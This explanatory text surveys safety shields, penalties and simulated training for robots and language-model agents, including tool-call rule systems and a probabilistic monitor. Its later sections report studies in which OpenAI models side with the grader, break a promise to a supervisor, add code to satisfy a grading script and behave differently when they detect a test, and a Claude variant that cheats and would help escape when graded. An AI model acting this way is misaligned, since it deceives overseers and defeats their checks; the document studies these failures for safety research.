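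Hsu and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, with three runs in each. It did better than robots trained by the other methods, and its results were consistent with the bound. But 30 runs are only a rough check, since chance alone could move the result by about 16 points either way if the true success rate were 70%. The bound also applies only if the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, which simulated training cannot establish.

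Other robot trials suggest that simulated training benefits from a second safety measure. In *Real-DRL* (2025), a policy trained in simulation with random delays and forces was unsafe on a real four-legged robot. The full system, which continues learning on the robot under a safeguard, kept it safe. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) combined a limit on the worst outcomes in training with a formal check of the finished policy. A wheeled robot's success rate was 98.3% in simulation and 90.0% across 500 real trials, but its safety rate stayed at about 99%. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulator, so the trials did not test what happens when the simulator leaves out an obstacle.

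### One learned model for practice and checking

When no simulator exists, an agent can learn a model of its environment from recorded data and practise inside it. Researchers call this a Dyna-style method. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, used the same learned model to train a safety filter as well. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

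1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state from the data collected so far.
2. Train a filter entirely inside this model.
3. Train the policy with the filter on, partly in the model and partly in the real environment.
4. Add the new real data to the old.

Dyna-SAuR's filter has to avoid both failures and situations where the networks' predictions disagree too much to be trusted. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that avoids both. Otherwise the episode ends with a reward of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ is 0.99. A further term discourages the filter from blocking more than necessary. At first the filter confines the agent to familiar situations, but it permits more as the data grow. The policy also receives a penalty equal to the size of each correction, so the method combines shielding, reward shaping and simulated practice.

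Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole while driving to a goal, and on a two-legged walker. It had at least 100 times fewer failures in training than three other methods, and at most one failure in each of ten runs on the cart task. A similar method without any safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks.

These counts leave out the initial data, which was collected without safety constraints over 30,000 steps on the cart task and 4 million on the walker. The comparison is fair in that the other methods received the same data or an equal number of uncounted steps. But on a real walker, most of the falls might happen in those 4 million steps, unless the designers already had recordings from another controller.

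The approach then depends on the networks disagreeing wherever their predictions are wrong. On the cart task, Eisele and colleagues compared predictions with the true next states and found only small errors wherever the algorithm classified the model as reliable. They checked only single-step predictions in one training run, and Singh's tests on the four-legged robot showed that accurate single-step predictions do not ensure accurate longer ones.

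Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, also used one learned model for both purposes. Before each action, their shield simulates several possible futures, and a backup policy takes over if too many contain a violation. Without a safety penalty, returns varied widely, probably because the task policy kept heading for a hazard and the shield kept stopping it. Learning was more stable with penalties that made the task policy account for safety.

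In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), the agent learns a model of a grid for planning, while the designers supply a separate safety model and a fallback controller. If the agent's plan is unsafe within the next N steps, the shield searches the agent's model for a better route, replacing any unsafe action on the way.

The agent trained on an open grid, and four obstacles were then placed across its usual path. Without a shield, the agent hit an obstacle. An ordinary shield made it stop in front of one and stay there. With N = 1, the agent found a way round without retraining, and its routes were on average 6% longer than the shortest safe ones. The agent's model was out of date, but the safety model was correct for the changed grid. A shield that used the agent's model would have allowed the collision.

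### When two layers share a mistake

Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulator with a penalty of 200 for a fall, then stops learning and works with a shield that blocks any route with an estimated risk of 0.01 or more. If only the simulator underestimates the staircase risk, at 0.005, the robot chooses the short route and the shield blocks it. If only the shield uses 0.005, it would allow the short route, but the robot never chooses it. The robot doesn't fall in either case. If both use 0.005, it falls about 20 times in 1,000 trips, the same as with simulator training alone.

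A penalty on corrections doesn't help here, because the shield makes no corrections.

The chance of such a joint failure depends on where the estimates come from. As before, 200 observed trips have a 9% chance of giving an estimate of 0.005 or less. If the simulator and the shield use separate, independent recordings, the chance that both are this wrong is 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.8%. If they share a recording, it is 9%. In general,

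P(both fail) = P(shield fails) × P(simulator fails, given that the shield fails)

Multiplying the two layers' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. Suppose each layer fails 5% of the time, and a fifth of those failures come from a cause that disables both. Both layers then fail together about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times the 0.25% that multiplication gives.

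Separate recordings are not always independent either. If both teams watched the stairs on dry days, both estimates will be too low when the floor is wet. A shield can sometimes detect that conditions have changed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a group of safety critics trained on a simulated four-legged robot became less certain when the terrain, noise or pushes went beyond their training. But the critics, like SPiDR's simulators, may all give the same wrong answer.

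### Choosing layers with different knowledge

Dyna-SAuR's policy and filter share a model, so an error the networks don't detect can cause mistakes in both. The two policies and the safety critic in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real learned in the same simulator and use the same camera. A camera image that makes a staircase look like flat floor could therefore make all three fail.

The real drone's layers were more independent. Its policy came from a simulator, but during the real flights its filter used a model fitted to real flight data. Collecting those data first meant accepting the risk of flying drones without the filter.

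A shield that uses no probabilities would pair well with the delivery robot's simulator, because an error in the estimate of 0.005 would not affect it. Such a shield is stricter, though, and both layers still fail if the designers don't know about the staircase.

None of these experiments compared how often both layers fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent. That comparison would need three measurements in the same environment: how often the policy causes a violation without the shield, how often the shield fails to prevent a violation when other policies propose dangerous actions, and how often violations happen with both in place. The safest place to make these measurements would be a separate simulator that neither layer's designers had used.

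## Do the techniques carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads an instruction in ordinary language, plans steps and carries them out with software tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a bank's payment system. Developers train many of these agents with reinforcement learning and have built counterparts of all three techniques. They check tool calls before the calls run, reward good conduct, and let agents practise on copies of real software. The proofs behind the original techniques mostly don't apply to these versions.

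### Rules for tool calls

The nearest thing to a shield is a program that sits between the model and its tools. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing its rules. A rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, one or more checks, and an enforcement, which takes effect if every check comes out true. One of their examples guards a payment:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to transfer money.
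- **Check:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Enforcement:** the user must confirm the transfer.

AgentSpec is a post-shield, since the model chooses an action freely and AgentSpec then checks it against rules. For example, when a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the payment goes through if the recipient is the user's son, but the user can stop it if the agent has picked a new colleague also called Bob. Other rules end the task, run a fixed action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and let it plan again. Each check takes milliseconds.

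Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a household agent that received ten kinds of hazardous instruction, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the instructions of a given kind, and with them it carried out none. The rules also lowered its success rate on harmless tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%.

They also gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. By their counts, the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Of the 89 they did not flag, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's program did not contain the flaw it had been told to write. Without these two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities (programs that leak secrets indirectly, such as through their running time), where the rules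 flagged 3 of 25 programs.

These rates are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle unforeseen hazards, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, they had o1, an OpenAI model, write rules after seeing a few examples and tested those rules on other cases. The rules caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the household hazards, and they kept a self-driving car within the law in five of eight scenarios.

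### Predicting trouble from past runs

Some violations have no single action that a rule could block. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that starts boiling water and then goes to fetch a package. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It is allowed to turn on the stove and to leave the room, so the violation occurs only if it stays away too long.

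Their monitor, ProbGuard, estimates how likely such a run is to end badly:

1. Experts choose the yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The program counts the moves between states in recorded runs. In one example, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 17%.
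3. It adds a small constant α to the count of every move that could happen, so that a move missing from the recordings does not look impossible.
4. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

With the third step, the estimate for a move is

P = (n + α) / (N + αk)

where n is the number of times the move occurs in the recordings, N is the number of all moves from that state, and k is the number of different moves that could happen there.

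In household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% when it responded by prompting the model again, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving scenarios, the monitor predicted violations up to 16 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

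ProbGuard resembles the probabilistic shield for Pac-Man, but it calculates a different risk. The Pac-Man shield finds the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from a state. ProbGuard's model has no actions, so it can only estimate the risk of the agent's usual behavior. If the stove is on and the agent could stay in the kitchen, the lowest possible risk is zero. But if the agent stayed away too long in 30% of the recorded runs, ProbGuard puts the probability of safety at 0.7 and intervenes at any threshold above that.

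This takes the agent's habits into account, which is useful because developers cannot trust a language model to choose the safest action. But they cannot tell from the predictions which action would avoid the danger. The predictions also depend on how the recorded agent behaved, so developers who replace the language model will probably need new recordings.

### What a robot's shield has and these lack

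The hot-water tank's shield could calculate that opening the valve is unsafe above 93 litres because its designers knew how fast water can flow. Nobody has comparable limits for an email or a terminal command, whose effects depend on other programs and on how people respond. AgentSpec therefore relies on the person writing the rules to know in advance which tool call is the last safe place to step in, rather than working backwards from a violation to find it. The payment rule, for instance, checks only who receives the money, so it would let the agent send a family member the user's entire savings.

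People also disagree about which states are unsafe. Everyone agrees that a robot should not fall down the stairs, but an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself may be unacceptable in a hospital and welcome in a research laboratory, as Wang and colleagues point out in *AgentSpec*. In their own test, the rules flagged all 24 programs in a category called unsafe deserialization (loading stored data in a way that could run hidden code). Wang and colleagues inspected the programs, judged them all harmless and let them run. ProbGuard assumes that experts have already settled what counts as unsafe.

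A formal shield guarantees that no violation can happen as long as its model is correct. Without a complete model or an agreed specification, developers must rely on measured violation rates, which apply only to the kinds of hazard tested.

### What a penalty teaches a language model

A penalty for falling lowers the delivery robot's estimated value for the short route, and the robot has no information that somebody designed the penalty. A language model can contain a good deal of information about how developers train language models, so the same penalty may instead teach it to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

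In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

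Such a model is hard to recognize because it behaves just as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in the first style, the measure is

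R(grader prefers it, users do not) − R(users prefer it, grader does not)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The paper compares the grader with OpenAI's leadership in the same way. To check the method, the paper applies it to models trained to please a known party, and the method correctly identifies that party.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

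Another test concerned honesty. The model had promised its supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version became honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The documents did not make it dishonest, since it already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before reading any.

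Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication on the open model Olmo 3, found no such effect when it compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result.

The proofs about penalties don't cover this problem. Suppose the delivery robot can see a light that is on whenever somebody is counting its falls, and the light stays on throughout training. One policy always takes the long route, while another does so only when the light is on and takes the short route when it is off. Under either policy, the robot earns 8 on every training trip and never falls, so no penalty, however large, favours the first policy. Once the light goes off, the second policy leads to about 20 falls in 1,000 trips.

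Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models. Training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model which behaviour the grader penalizes in that setting. If the model predicts the grader correctly, it always scores well, so training cannot correct the model's reasons for its behaviour.

### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Training can reinforce traits that developers did not intend to reward, as appears to have happened with OpenAI's o3 thinking about its grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace the mostly qualitative arguments on this question.

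A simple case shows how a trait can spread. Suppose half of an agent's training runs show some trait and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the other half earn 0.5. If training makes each kind of run more common in proportion to its reward, the trait's share rises from 50% to 0.35/0.60, or about 58%. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, expresses this as

change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

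where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together. Here it is 0.05, and 0.05/0.6 is about 0.08. The trait need not cause the higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small artificial policy with a reward that never mentioned the trait, and varied how common the trait was at the start and how closely it went along with good actions. Traits that went along with good actions spread, and traits that went along with bad ones became less common.

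A penalty for violations therefore favours every trait that is common in unpenalised runs. These traits include caution and a habit of working out which violations the grader can detect. To favour caution alone, developers would need training tasks in which the two traits lead to different scores.

Rewarding a model for good conduct can still improve its behaviour quite broadly. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations, which made up a small share of its training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception. This is good evidence that the trained traits carry over to new subjects, but weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody grades,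 because a reward-seeking model could also do well on all 53 tests.

### Practice on copied software

Programming is easy to simulate because developers can put a software project in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, and let a thousand agents each work on an identical copy. Other tools are harder to simulate. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on how laboratories train their models, explains that a thousand agents cannot practise buying things on Amazon's real website because the company would detect and block them. Developers have to build imitations of shops, Gmail and the messaging program Slack, and each one takes a lot of work.

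A language model can also simulate the tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang et al.) describes ToolEmu, which uses one to predict the results of an agent's actions before they run. This takes much less work than copying Gmail, but the predictions are only as good as the model's knowledge of the real tool.

Agents exploit mistakes in these sandboxes, much as the robotic fish exploited its simplified water. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a version of o3 added irrelevant code to its answer because a grading script in the sandbox checked for it. In their tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of runs and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. The researchers designed these tests to bring out such behaviour, so the rates in ordinary training are probably lower.

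The fish's flutter would have visibly failed in real water, but an answer written to satisfy a grading script may look perfectly good to a user, who doesn't have the script to compare it with.

### When the agent can tell a test from real use

For a robot, the reality gap comes from errors in the simulator's physics, and engineers can narrow it by calibration. A language-model agent can behave differently even in a perfect copy of its real tools if anything reveals that it is being tested. With a perfect copy, the simulation lemma's error m is zero, and so is its bound on the difference between simulated and real costs. But that bound doesn't apply if the agent behaves differently when tested, because the lemma assumes that it follows the same policy in both places.

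An agent that recognizes a test can look safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues show a run in which the prompt stated a conflict between what the grader and the user wanted. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, took this as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The researchers therefore taught their models about the grader through documents instead of stating its preferences in the prompt.

It can also make an agent look more dangerous. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable training tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat on tests. In ordinary conversations it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but it would do both when the prompt stated that its work would be graded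 and a grader was clearly visible. Testing it only on graded tasks would have overestimated the danger to ordinary users, while testing it only in conversations would have missed the danger.

Training a robot's policy in many different simulators can often make it more reliable. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical study of a simplified training process, suggests that more varied training could also make language models more likely to develop reward-seeking. Suppose an agent trains equally on 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind earns extra reward in 1% of the runs, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the study's model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough. This remains a hypothesis about real language models, but it means that developers cannot assume that more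 kinds of simulated task will make an agent's good behaviour carry over to real use.
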